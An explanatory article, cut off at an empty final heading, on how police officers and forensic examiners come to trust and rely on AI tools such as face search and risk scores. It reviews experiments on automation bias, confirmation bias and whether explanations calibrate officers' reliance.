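# How police officers and forensic examiners decide whether to rely on an AI system's judgement

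## What it means to trust a machine's judgement in an investigation

Police investigators and forensic examiners now use suggestions from software in part of their work, such as a list of possible faces or a score for a suspect's risk of reoffending. Research on their trust in artificial intelligence (AI) covers how they decide whether to act on a suggestion, and how often they follow correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. Much of the vocabulary comes from older studies of automation in general. It needs careful use because the everyday word "trust" covers several things, and one can be present in a case without the others.

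Suppose a detective investigating a robbery has a still of someone's face from a shop's security camera, but no name. She sends the still for a face search and receives a candidate list of photographs of people already on file, ranked by how closely each resembles the face in the still. The man at the top looks like a match to her. She can start investigating him, go further down the list, look for a better image and search again, or set the list aside and return to her witnesses.

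How much of this choice falls on the detective depends on the department. *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*, a trade-press report in Biometric Update, describes a force whose officers submit an image and receive the ranked list themselves. At the New York City Police Department (NYPD), specialists review the results first, according to its policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). Software compares the still with arrest and parole photographs and returns a pool of candidates. Trained investigators compare each candidate's eyes, ears, hairline, scars and other features with the still. Colleagues review any possible match, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The detective receives a report on the approved candidate, with a notice that a possible match does not by itself give probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest in the United States.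 Before she can arrest him, she needs corroborating evidence of his involvement, obtained independently of the search.

Other authorities take the same position. The US Department of Justice advises agencies to use a result only as a lead, and to look through the top candidates by hand before focusing on one. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, says investigators must follow the rule on corroboration.

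These rules exist partly because a candidate list shows only who resembles the robber. Many systems give each photograph a similarity score, which measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. That probability also depends on how many people are in the database, since a bigger one holds more strangers who look like the robber, and on whether the robber is in it. A robber with no arrest record in New York does not appear among the NYPD's photographs, so a search for him can return only other people.

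Face search is one aid among many. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, list software that forecasts crime, analyses DNA, detects gunshots, reads licence plates and predicts who will reoffend. They also cite a count in which almost half of the police departments in American cities of a million or more people regularly use facial recognition. Fingerprint examiners receive candidate lists much like the detective's, and some officers receive draft reports from a language model. Face searches can be retrospective or live. Retrospective searches, like the detective's, compare a stored image with a database after the crime. British police make more than 300,000 of them a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Live systems compare the faces of passers-by with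 a watchlist. In all of these uses, the software makes a suggestion and a person makes the final decision.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In this literature, trust is the belief that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and an error could harm them. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025), a study of crime-prediction software with retired Dutch police officers, takes this definition from Lee and See (2004), whose *Trust in Automation* remains the standard reference. Both conditions hold for the detective. She cannot tell from the list whether the man at the top is the robber, and if he is not, she loses time and perhaps the case. But most of the harm would fall on him, which the definition largely leaves out and which is a reason to doubt that an officer's own sense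 of risk will make her careful enough.

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one feels or says about it. Lee and See treat it as a choice between engaging and disengaging the machine, but they add that in practice it is often a matter of degree. For example, the detective relies on the search a little if she looks up the top candidate's address, more if she shows his photograph to a witness, and a great deal if she arrests him.

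Trust is a belief and reliance is an act, though each influences the other. According to *Trust in automation*, trust guides reliance most where a machine is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand it fully. Reliance also depends on other pressures, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. Time is a strong inducement in police work. A British government guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, puts a traditional hunt for a suspect at two weeks or more on average, and a search with the software at hours or even minutes. A detective who has little trust in the software may use it anyway because she has forty other cases, while one who trusts it completely still cannot arrest on its result alone because department policy forbids it.

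Researchers distinguish stated trust, which is what people say about a system, from behavioural trust, which is how far its advice changes their decisions. Kennedy and colleagues cite earlier research that found surprisingly little correlation between the two.

A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs, and it has to be judged on the task at hand, since software that does well with a sharp, full-face photograph may do badly with a dim one taken from above. The NYPD's specialists reject images that are too poor to search, which is in effect a rule about when the software should not be trusted.

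### Calibrated trust and the two ways of missing it

Trust is calibrated, or appropriate, when it matches the system's accuracy on the task. Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it from people's decisions, which they sort by whether the system was right and whether the person followed its judgement.

| | Person follows the output | Person overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
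| **System is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

A detective over-relies on the system if she pursues the man at the top of its list and he is innocent, and under-relies if she dismisses him and he is the robber. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse.

The table simplifies the work of an investigation. A candidate list can be useful even when its top candidate is wrong, as when the robber is fourth, and a detective who reads the whole list relies on it differently from one who stops at the first face. A single bad outcome is also weak evidence about anyone's calibration, which shows in the pattern over many cases. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and someone follows it when it is wrong, with no sign of the error, she falls in the over-reliance box even though her trust matched the system's record. The same level of trust can also justify one act and not another.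 A candidate who is probably the robber is worth an afternoon's enquiries, but that is far short of grounds for taking him into custody.

### Three biases, and what each predicts

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) broadly defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. In an investigation, this means following the machine's output instead of checking the other evidence. Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more credit to information that agrees with what one already thinks, whatever its source. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues trace under-reliance to causes besides past errors, such as people's inflated view of their own ability, systems whose workings they cannot interpret, and an initial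 discomfort with automation.

The biases are easiest to tell apart when the machine's output contradicts the officer's view. Suppose the detective already suspects the shopkeeper's former business partner, whose photograph is on file, but the search ranks a stranger first and leaves the partner off the list. With automation bias, she would drop the partner and pursue the stranger without returning to the evidence that made her suspect the partner. With confirmation bias, she would keep to the partner and dismiss the result because the light was bad or the robber had his head down. With algorithm aversion, she would also keep to the partner, but because the result came from a machine, and the same opinion from a colleague with a good eye for faces would have swayed her more.

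Confirmation bias and algorithm aversion could each have led her to ignore the search, so an observer who saw only that she ignored it could not tell which was at work. It would help to see whether she welcomes a search result that agrees with her, as confirmation bias would lead her to do, or still gives it little weight, as aversion would. It would also help to give her identical advice under a human name. Even then, she may have overridden the software without bias. The light may really have been bad, and good evidence against the partner ought to outweigh a doubtful match.

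The biases can also follow one another. Once the detective has accepted the stranger as her suspect, confirmation bias can lead her to read new evidence as support for the software's match, so that a vague alibi sounds like a lie. Corroboration therefore has to be independent of the search. If a witness picks out the stranger's photograph because he looks like the robber, that adds less than it seems to, because the search selected him for the same resemblance.

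### How researchers measure reliance

In most experiments on advice from AI, participants make a decision alone, see the advice, and then make a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found this order in 20 of them. They also found that 20 of the 22 tested novices, so the methods are better established than any conclusion about professionals.

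The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the system's. It is easy to compute but easy to misread, because it counts agreement with wrong answers the same as agreement with correct ones. Suppose software compares 100 pairs of fingerprints, labels each pair as coming from the same person or from different people, and is right about 90 pairs. Examiner A follows all 90 correct labels and overrides all ten wrong ones, so her agreement rate is 90% and she makes no mistakes. Examiner B overrides ten of the correct labels and follows all ten wrong ones. His agreement rate is also 90%, but he gets 20 pairs wrong. Someone who accepted every label without checking it would have an agreement rate of 100% and get only ten pairs wrong, half as many as Examiner B.

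Agreement is also a weak measure of reliance because people can agree with a system without relying on it. An examiner who had already reached the same answer alone has not relied on anything, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the first decision already matches the advice. The switch rate deals with this by counting how often people abandon their first answer for the system's, but papers calculate it differently. If an examiner initially disagrees with the software on 20 of 100 pairs and switches on 11 of them, her switch rate is 11% by the definition that Mehrotra and colleagues use, which counts all trials, and 55% by the formula in Raees and Papangelis, which counts only the initial disagreements. A reader comparing two studies needs to know which definition each one uses.

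Neither version shows whether the examiner was right to switch, which researchers can judge only if they know the correct answers. Suppose the software was right on 12 of those 20 disagreements and the examiner on the other eight, and she switched on nine of the 12 and two of the eight. She took correct advice over her own mistaken view 75% of the time (9 of 12), and kept her own correct view against mistaken advice 75% of the time (6 of 8). Raees and Papangelis call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. These measures are stricter than the two-by-two table, which also counts it as over-reliance when an examiner was wrong before she saw the advice and stayed wrong.

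Many judgements in criminal justice are estimates on a scale, and for these the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose an officer puts the chance that a suspect will reoffend at 40%, then sees the software's figure of 70% and revises the estimate to 55%. The officer has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, so the weight given to the software's figure is |55 − 40| ÷ |70 − 40| = 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. Staying at 40% would give a weight of 0, and adopting 70% would give 1.

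The formula has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, because the divisor is then zero. It also ignores the direction of movement, so an officer who reacted against the software and dropped to 25% would also score 0.5, and researchers have to decide what to do with such answers. Kennedy and colleagues also report the distance between the final estimate and the advice, which is 15 points in the example. A small distance doesn't show that the officer used the advice, though. An officer who began at 68% and never moved would end two points from the advice having given it no weight.

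No single weight is correct in every case. If the officer's and the software's estimates were equally accurate and their errors unrelated, splitting the difference would be the best policy on average, so the ideal weight would be 0.5. The more accurate the software is relative to the officer, the higher the weight should be. A reported weight of 0.3 therefore measures how much officers relied on the software, but we can't judge whether that reliance was well calibrated without also knowing how accurate both were.

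These measures suit casework less well than laboratory experiments. The detective with the still image from a camera had no suspect before the list arrived, so she had no first answer to switch from and no first estimate to put into the formula. A drafted report may not contain a single answer to accept or reject, since an officer can keep one paragraph and rewrite the next. For such text, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much the person changes before using it. It is also often impossible to establish the right answer. Mehrotra and colleagues note that nobody could prove which patrol location was correct without complete information about every area, and in their experiment they had to decide in advance which locations would count as correct.

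## Experiments in which officers receive advice that fits or contradicts their own view

Automation bias and confirmation bias are easiest to tell apart when a machine's advice contradicts the officer's own view, so some researchers control whether the advice fits what officers would decide on their own. Few such experiments have used police officers, and the most comprehensive of these took place in the Netherlands in May 2021.

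### An invented system that predicts escape routes

For *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) sent a survey to about 400 street-level officers through four local police departments. Of the 152 who responded, 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios. Each scenario put the officer on patrol near a crime that had just happened, with few other units close by. A fictional system, similar to one the Dutch police were developing, identified two places the suspects might pass and recommended one. The officer then chose where to wait.

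In one scenario, two burglars had fled north on a scooter with a German number plate. In another, two people had robbed a cash machine and driven west in a fast car. In the third, someone had stabbed a person during an argument and driven off east. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place an experienced colleague would favour. For the cash machine robbery, it was the motorway entrance, because such robbers usually flee by motorway. For each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned whether an officer received advice that fitted or contradicted this professional judgement, and whether the advice came with an explanation. The officers completed 294 scenarios with advice in total, and each officer saw at most three.

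Before they began, officers read that tests had shown that the system estimated escape routes better than a human in most cases, and that they should take its advice seriously. They also read that their own knowledge and intuition still mattered and that they could ignore the advice. The same page included a note that the system was fictional, so it is hard to know how much weight the officers gave the claim about tests.

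After choosing a place, officers answered five questions about the advice, such as whether the system had used the right information and whether its recommendation was correct. Their stated trust was the average of the five answers, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Advice | Completed scenarios | Mean trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting, no explanation | 72 | 4.73 |
| Contradicting, with explanation | 90 | 4.98 |
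| Fitting, no explanation | 56 | 5.26 |
| Fitting, with explanation | 76 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it fit their own view, by 0.38 of a point (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62, p = 0.003). Explanations had no detectable effect (p = 0.33). Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). In the paper's regression, an officer who rated the advice at 4 had about a 52% chance of following it, compared with about 63% for one who rated it at 6.

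Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought". The word "only" goes too far, because trust in contradicting advice stayed well above the scale's midpoint of 4. The gap between the two kinds of advice was about a third of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small to moderate. Officers in a fifth group, which the paper leaves out of its analysis, learned only that the suspects were equally likely to pass either place. They rated the system at about 5.0 on average, roughly a tenth of a point higher than officers whose expectations the system contradicted.

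The order of the questions may also explain part of the link between trust and following the advice. Officers rated the advice after deciding whether to follow it, and one of the five questions asked whether the recommendation was correct. Officers who had just gone to the other place could hardly say it was, so their decision may have influenced their rating.

### How often officers followed contradicting advice

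The paper does not report how often officers followed each kind of advice, but the rates can be calculated from Selten's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Can explainable AI mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms in street-level police work?* (2021), which lists the choices made in every group. Officers followed advice that fit their own view in 114 of 132 cases (86%) and advice that contradicted it in 56 of 162 (35%).

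Some of that 35% would have gone to the same place without any advice. In the fifth group, which received no recommendation, officers chose the place they were expected not to favour in 18 of 67 cases (27%). The share was about eight percentage points higher with contradicting advice, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Fitting advice raised the share who went to the favoured place by about 13 points, from 73% to 86% (p = 0.02).

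This contrast is the main behavioural evidence for confirmation bias over automation bias, and it is fragile. One shift was statistically significant and the other was not, but that doesn't show that the two shifts differ, and in groups this small the difference between a shift of eight points and one of 13 means little. The pattern also varies between scenarios. This table gives the share of officers who chose the less expected place.

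| Scenario | No recommendation | Fitting advice | Contradicting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 50% (12 of 24) | 31% (13 of 42) | 48% (25 of 52) |
| Cash machine | 22% (4 of 18) | 7% (3 of 46) | 32% (18 of 57) |
| Stabbing | 8% (2 of 25) | 5% (2 of 44) | 25% (13 of 53) |

Officers who received no recommendation split evenly on the burglary, so in that scenario they had no shared judgement for advice to fit or contradict. In each of the other two scenarios, most of them chose the same place. Across those two, contradicting advice doubled the share of officers who went to the less expected place, from 14% (6 of 43) to 28% (31 of 110). It seems to have moved about one in six of the officers who would otherwise have gone where their experience pointed. The rise falls slightly short of conventional significance, but it is the kind of shift that automation bias would produce. The thesis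 reports a significant effect in the stabbing scenario, where nine of 28 officers followed contradicting advice that came without an explanation, compared with two of 25 who went to the same place unprompted (p = 0.04).

Most officers kept to their own view and a minority gave it up. That minority might be larger on a real shift. The officers filled in the survey at their own pace, whereas the system they were imagining is meant for the first ten minutes after a crime, and the thesis lists a heavy mental load as one of the main causes of automation bias. They had also never used the system. Studies that find strong automation bias mostly come from aviation and healthcare, where people have used reliable machines for years, and the officers could not form a similar habit of reliance from three fictional cases without feedback. Finally, no one in the survey had to explain to a superior why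 they ignored the advice. Selten and colleagues cite earlier research on crime-prediction software, which found that German officers had less freedom than Dutch officers to depart from its recommendations.

### Confirmation bias or sound judgement

Even if officers do discount advice that contradicts them, this need not be a bias. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers will take the motorway, and that the system picks the right one of two places 70% of the time, whatever she thinks. If it recommends the motorway, the chance that its advice is correct is

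(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or about 90%.

If it recommends the other place, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 37%.

An officer who weighed the evidence perfectly would trust advice that fits her view far more than advice that contradicts it, and would go to the motorway in both cases. In this simple setting, she should switch only if the system's accuracy is higher than her confidence in her own view. The finding that officers trust advice more when it agrees with them therefore fits both biased and well-calibrated officers.

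To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know how sure the officer was before the advice arrived, how accurate the system is, and preferably which place was right. The Dutch experiment had none of these. Officers made a single decision, after seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate a switch rate or a weight of advice for any individual. The suspects did not exist, so neither place was correct. The only information officers received about accuracy was that the system usually beat a human. An officer who believed this and thought she was about as good as her colleagues should have followed the system more often than not. On that reading, officers relied on the system too little, because they followed contradicting advice 35% of the time.

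Selten and colleagues take their result as a sign that officers could correct faulty advice to some extent, and as a warning that it would be hard to change officers' minds even with a fair and accurate system. Both may be true, but the experiment contained neither faulty nor accurate advice, which limits what it can show about errors.

An experiment in Colombia comes closer to the second of these possibilities. González, De Martini and colleagues (*Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, preliminary draft, 2026) studied how police predict crime from figures that include only the crimes that come to light. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 robberies a year, and victims report 80 in one and 40 in the other. An officer who takes the reports at face value will conclude that the first neighbourhood has twice as many robberies. Dividing each figure by its reporting rate (80 ÷ 0.8 and 40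 ÷ 0.4) gives 100 for both.

According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, which lists economics experiments, high-ranking officers of Colombia's National Police had to estimate the underlying level of crime in different areas. Many ignored reporting rates, and many others corrected for them only when the arithmetic was easy. González and colleagues then tested an algorithm that makes the correction. It did not improve the officers' predictions, because those who neglected reporting rates, and so most needed the advice, overrode its recommendations. This is better evidence of miscalibrated reliance than the Dutch survey, because the officers' own view rested on an identifiable mistake. The final figures may still change.

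Officers in both experiments already had an opinion, so neither experiment is very relevant to face searches that begin without a suspect. Police have arrested innocent people because of mistaken matches in such searches.

### The same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert

The Dutch officers received advice only from a machine, so they might have been just as reluctant to follow a colleague in the control room. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that gave people identical advice under two labels.

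Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score and half read that consultants had, but all of them read that it was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose between the score and the evaluation. Dismissing the teacher with the lowest score counted as following the advice.

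Few participants followed the advice. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5% followed the algorithm and 11.9% followed the consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was significant. If automation bias means deferring more to a machine than to a person who gives the same advice, these participants did not show it. The low rates are weak evidence about calibration, though, because a score that really was 95% accurate would have deserved more weight than participants gave it.

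The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice selectively when it suits a stereotype. The teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan one for others. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when her name was Moroccan and 8.6% when it was Dutch. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, so they used a one-sided test, and the result was significant (p = 0.04). With the more usual two-sided test, it would not have been significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.08).

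The effect is weaker still for algorithms alone. When the score came from consultants, the share who followed it rose from 6.2% for the Dutch name to 12.9% for the Moroccan one. When it came from an algorithm, the share rose by one percentage point, from 10.6% to 11.6%, and this small rise is the experiment's only evidence of selective use of an algorithm's advice. The experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

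The participants who followed algorithms when the advice matched their prejudices were members of the public, though later work sometimes cites this research as showing that civil servants, or decision-makers in general, do so. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants from national and local bodies, including police and defence, and the result went the other way. They dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often than the one with the Dutch name (5.0% against 8.3%), and they followed the algorithm less often than the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%). Both differences were significant.

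The timing probably explains a good deal of this. The survey went out in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud. A third of the participants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the algorithm and the consultants did about equally well (6.9% and 8.8%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also consider that the civil servants may have taken care not to appear prejudiced because the survey panel had links to the government, which the experiment cannot rule out.

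An officer who expects robbers to take the motorway is drawing on experience, while one who expects a robber to have a particular ethnic background may only be repeating a stereotype. In the data, both would appear as greater trust in advice that fits the officer's view. A human check protects against a biased system only if the officer's own expectations are not biased in the same way.

People do not always choose which advice to use by whether they agree with it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of real discussions among caseworkers and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Someone who looked only at cases with high scores would have thought the caseworkers relied heavily on the tool.

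### Whether explanations calibrate trust

Many designers and regulators hope that explanations will calibrate trust, but an explanation can only do this if it helps people tell good advice from bad. One that raises trust in all advice only makes the system more persuasive. This could easily happen among the public, since Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* that explanations of any kind increased citizens' trust in police algorithms.

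Laboratory studies of other tasks have had mixed results. Mehrotra and colleagues cite one study in which visual explanations helped people use a classifier's recommendations appropriately, another in which explanations did not help people taking automated financial advice, and several in which explanations led people to rely too much on a system.

In the escape-route experiment, explanations made almost no difference to what officers did. Officers followed contradicting advice in 36% of cases without an explanation and 33% with one, and fitting advice in 86% and 87%. The effect of explanations on trust is less certain than the paper's wording suggests. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.13 of a point to a rise of 0.40, which would be as large as the effect of fit. Selten calculates in the thesis that the study could reliably detect an effect on decisions only if explanations changed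 what at least 15% of officers did.

The explanations also gave little information. In the cash machine scenario, the officer read that the system had considered one place because such robbers often flee by motorway, and the other because waiting there would stop them from escaping into the next town. The system had then calculated that one was better. The officer got a reason for each place but none for preferring one to the other, so an officer who disagreed with the advice also received an argument for her own opinion. Nothing in the text could have revealed an error, such as the system not knowing about a closed road. The thesis recommends testing explanations that do reveal mistakes, which would be a much better test of calibration.

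The second experiment on people with police experience used much richer explanations. Mehrotra and colleagues recruited 12 retired Dutch officers, aged 65 to 70 and mostly from senior posts. They had found serving officers hesitant to take part because of discussions around the European Union's new AI Act. The researchers then ran the same task with 180 lay people recruited online.

Each participant chose where to send a patrol in eight rounds of up to three minutes. In each round, they first read notes like those an officer might get from a diary or from intelligence colleagues, and picked one of several crime hotspots on a map. An AI assistant then made its own choice, and the participant made a final decision and rated their trust on a meter from −100 to +100. Correct choices earned ten points and wrong ones lost ten, but participants saw their score only at the end, so they could not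 learn how good the assistant was as they went.

Each participant saw the assistant's choice in the same format throughout, either with no explanation or with one in text, pictures or both. The text gave the assistant's confidence as a percentage, the share each factor had contributed, a similar past case and a note on the weather. The pictures contained the same information.

Officers who saw text and pictures together gave an average trust rating of 60.98, compared with 41.23 for the other formats, but they did not make better decisions. None of the researchers' measures of appropriate trust differed noticeably between formats.

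With 12 officers and four formats, however, each format had only three officers. If one of the three rates a system 60 points lower than another officer would have, the group's average falls by 20 points, which is the entire gap. Opinions that far apart were present in the sample. One officer in the group without explanations had rated his prior trust in such systems at 2 out of 10 and thought the use of AI in predictive policing fundamentally wrong. His ratings helped set the average with which the researchers compared the combined format. Random assignment evens out such differences in large groups, but it cannot do so with three people. The researchers report no significance test for the officers' ratings. Among the lay participants, with 45 people per format, format had no detectable effect on trust (p = 0.48), although people found the pictures and the combined version more useful than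 no explanation. The result for officers therefore supports little beyond running a larger study.

The finding that explanations did not improve decisions has a different weakness, which is that the researchers had to invent the answer key. For each of the eight rounds, they set the correct hotspot, whether the assistant was well or poorly informed about the area, and whether the officer had long or short experience there. According to their key, the assistant was right in four rounds and the notes were right in five. The assistant was right in two of the four rounds in which it was supposedly well informed, and in two of the four in which it was poorly informed.

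Even a perfect explanation of how well informed the assistant was would therefore not have helped an officer decide whether to follow it. The officer's own experience did matter, because the notes were right in all four rounds set in areas the officer supposedly knew well, but in only one of the four set in less familiar areas. Someone who followed the notes in familiar areas and the assistant elsewhere would have got six rounds right, while someone who always followed the notes would have got five. The officers averaged about four and the lay participants about three, so neither group got an obvious benefit from the assistant.

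These scores suggest poor calibration, but they can't show that explanations are useless for improving it, because there was so little to explain in the task. An explanation can help people tell good advice from bad only if something in it correlates with the quality of the advice.

The participants' comments are more informative about how reliance happens. Half of the officers wrote that they reasoned for themselves before looking at the assistant's choice, and some valued it mainly when it agreed with them, much as in the escape-route experiment. Lay people were more inclined to accept the assistant's choice as given. Twelve of them reported that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much work. A detailed explanation could plausibly increase over-reliance in this way, and a busy officer has at least as much reason as an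 online volunteer to skip the checking.

### Whether a risk score changes who feels responsible

None of these experiments tested whether advice from a machine changes how responsible officers feel for their decisions. This might affect reliance a good deal, because an officer who feels that the system has already decided has less reason to check. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc mention an older idea from automation research, that a decision aid can act as a "moral buffer" between a person and the consequences of a choice.

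A master's project at Brunel University of London sets out to measure this among people who work or have worked in law enforcement or intelligence. According to the College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, the study starts from the difference between legal accountability, which stays with the human analyst, and felt accountability, which may not. Each participant reads about a possible terrorism suspect over three screens, much as an analyst receives information bit by bit. The file contains five indicators (online searches, financial behaviour, associates, travel and purchases), each with a plausible innocent explanation, so the case stays ambiguous.

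A control group decides on the evidence in the file alone. Four other groups also see a simulated AI risk score, with a percentage for the model's accuracy and a suggested action. All participants then briefly describe how they reached their decision. Since everyone sees the same file, any difference between the control group and the others should come from the score. This measures the score's influence more cleanly than asking people in general terms whether a machine would influence them.

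The College of Policing was still advertising for participants in late July 2026, and it lists no results. The project aims for at least 120 responses, or about 24 in each group. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of analysts who escalate the case. If a risk score's effect is closer to the eight points by which contradicting advice moved the Dutch officers, the study will almost certainly miss it. As in the escape-route experiment, the case also has no correct answer, so a shift towards the score would show that analysts relied on it, but not whether they were wrong to do so.

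## What professionals say about AI and what they do with its advice

The Dutch experiments were small, and the officers received advice only from a machine. A larger American survey compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from people. It also asked respondents to explain their decisions in their own words, so its results can show how closely the trust they expressed matched their decisions.

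Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law enforcement or legal work in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About 29% had law enforcement experience, 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% were paralegals and 3% were judges, with some people in more than one group. Many did not work in criminal justice. The researchers did not limit the survey to people who had used algorithms at work, because earlier interviews suggested that most legal professionals did not recognise their everyday tools as algorithms. Any survey on the subject has this problem, because people cannot report how much they trust algorithms they don't know they are using.

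### Forecasts of reoffending

Each respondent read eight short profiles based on records of real defendants in Broward County, Florida. A profile gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Respondents estimated the chance that the defendant would commit another felony within two years, saw a forecast from another source, and could then revise their estimates.

The researchers randomly attributed the same forecast to a survey of 286 "people like yourself", a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had built from thousands of past records. They left out obvious cases by using only defendants with middling scores, from 3 to 8 out of 10, on COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts use.

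Most people stayed close to their own estimate. Across the three sources, 79% gave the advice less than half the weight, compared with 72% in a similar earlier experiment on a national sample. One lawyer, who had practised for almost 40 years and was not swayed by a judge's forecast, mentioned "a current district judge who was in diapers when I passed the bar".

The algorithm's forecast still moved people the most. The table gives the differences between sources in both samples.

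| Comparison | Professionals | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight for the judge over the survey | 12% | 7% |
| Extra weight for the algorithm over the judge | 6% | 6% |
| Final forecast closer to the judge's advice than to the survey's | 6 points | 3.5 points |
| Final forecast closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's | 1 point (not significant) | 2 points |

An extra 6% probably means a weight of advice 0.06 higher. If the advice was 30 points from someone's first estimate, that person would move 1.8 points further (0.06 × 30) when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the judge. This is good evidence against a strong aversion to algorithms in this task, but it shows only a slight preference for them.

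The wording may explain some of that preference. The algorithm's description mentioned thousands of past records, while the judge's mentioned only years of experience. The survey of "people like yourself" is also ambiguous. A police officer could have taken the phrase to mean either peers or the public, and the researchers describe these people both ways.

Kennedy and colleagues measured how far forecasts moved towards the advice but not whether they came true, so the study doesn't show whether 0.06 more weight was too much or too little. In earlier research, online workers who saw the same details about defendants predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. If the professionals were as accurate as those workers and the algorithm was as accurate as COMPAS, the ideal weight would be about a half. Most respondents gave less, so under-reliance would be the more common mistake in this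 task.

### A warrant based on a face match

Respondents also imagined that they were a judge and that investigators wanted a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. Depending on the version, an anonymous informant had recognised the suspect from footage on television, an eyewitness had picked him out of a book of mugshots, or a facial recognition program had identified him from the footage. The source was always 75% sure.

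About 48% of respondents were likely to issue the warrant and 42% were unlikely to. On the five-step scale, support was about a fifth of a step higher for the face match than for the informant. It was almost identical for the face match and the eyewitness, so respondents trusted the software about as much as an eyewitness with a book of mugshots. This is a weak endorsement, as the researchers describe that method as problematic because witnesses feel they have to pick someone.

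The scenario made the software easier to judge than it is in practice. A real face search gives only a similarity score, which is difficult to interpret, whereas the scenario stated that the program was 75% sure. It also offered no corroboration, yet nearly half of the respondents across all three sources were willing to authorise a search.

### A recommended sentence

In the last experiment, respondents chose a sentence of one to 20 years for a defendant with no criminal record who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. Guidelines suggested five to 15 years in prison. A probation officer, the prosecutors, an experienced judge or an algorithm described the defendant as low risk and recommended two years.

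Sentences were closest to two years when the advice came from the probation officer or the prosecutors. They were significantly further from two years when it came from the judge or the algorithm, with little difference between those two.

Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people may accept an algorithm's forecasts but not its judgement about punishment, or may be wary because American courts do not yet use AI to recommend sentences. Neither explanation accounts for the judge, who did no better than the algorithm. They also suggest that prosecutors' advice to be lenient may have seemed more convincing because prosecutors usually want longer sentences, so the advice went against their interests. This fits more of the results, but it explains the prosecutors better than the probation officer, whose job is not to press for punishment.

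### Whether law enforcement respondents differed

The researchers expected that people in law enforcement might resist algorithms that compete with their role as advisers. They found no significant difference between professions in any of the experiments. The difference closest to significance was that lawyers were somewhat more willing than paralegals to rely on the face match.

The comparison could easily have missed a modest difference. The sample had about 300 people with law enforcement experience, and each answered the warrant and sentencing questions only once, so there were about 100 answers for each source of identification and 75 for each source of sentencing advice. The researchers left judges out of the comparison because there were fewer than 30. They also note that many respondents were not the detectives and judges most likely to use these systems.

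### Distrust in words, reliance in numbers

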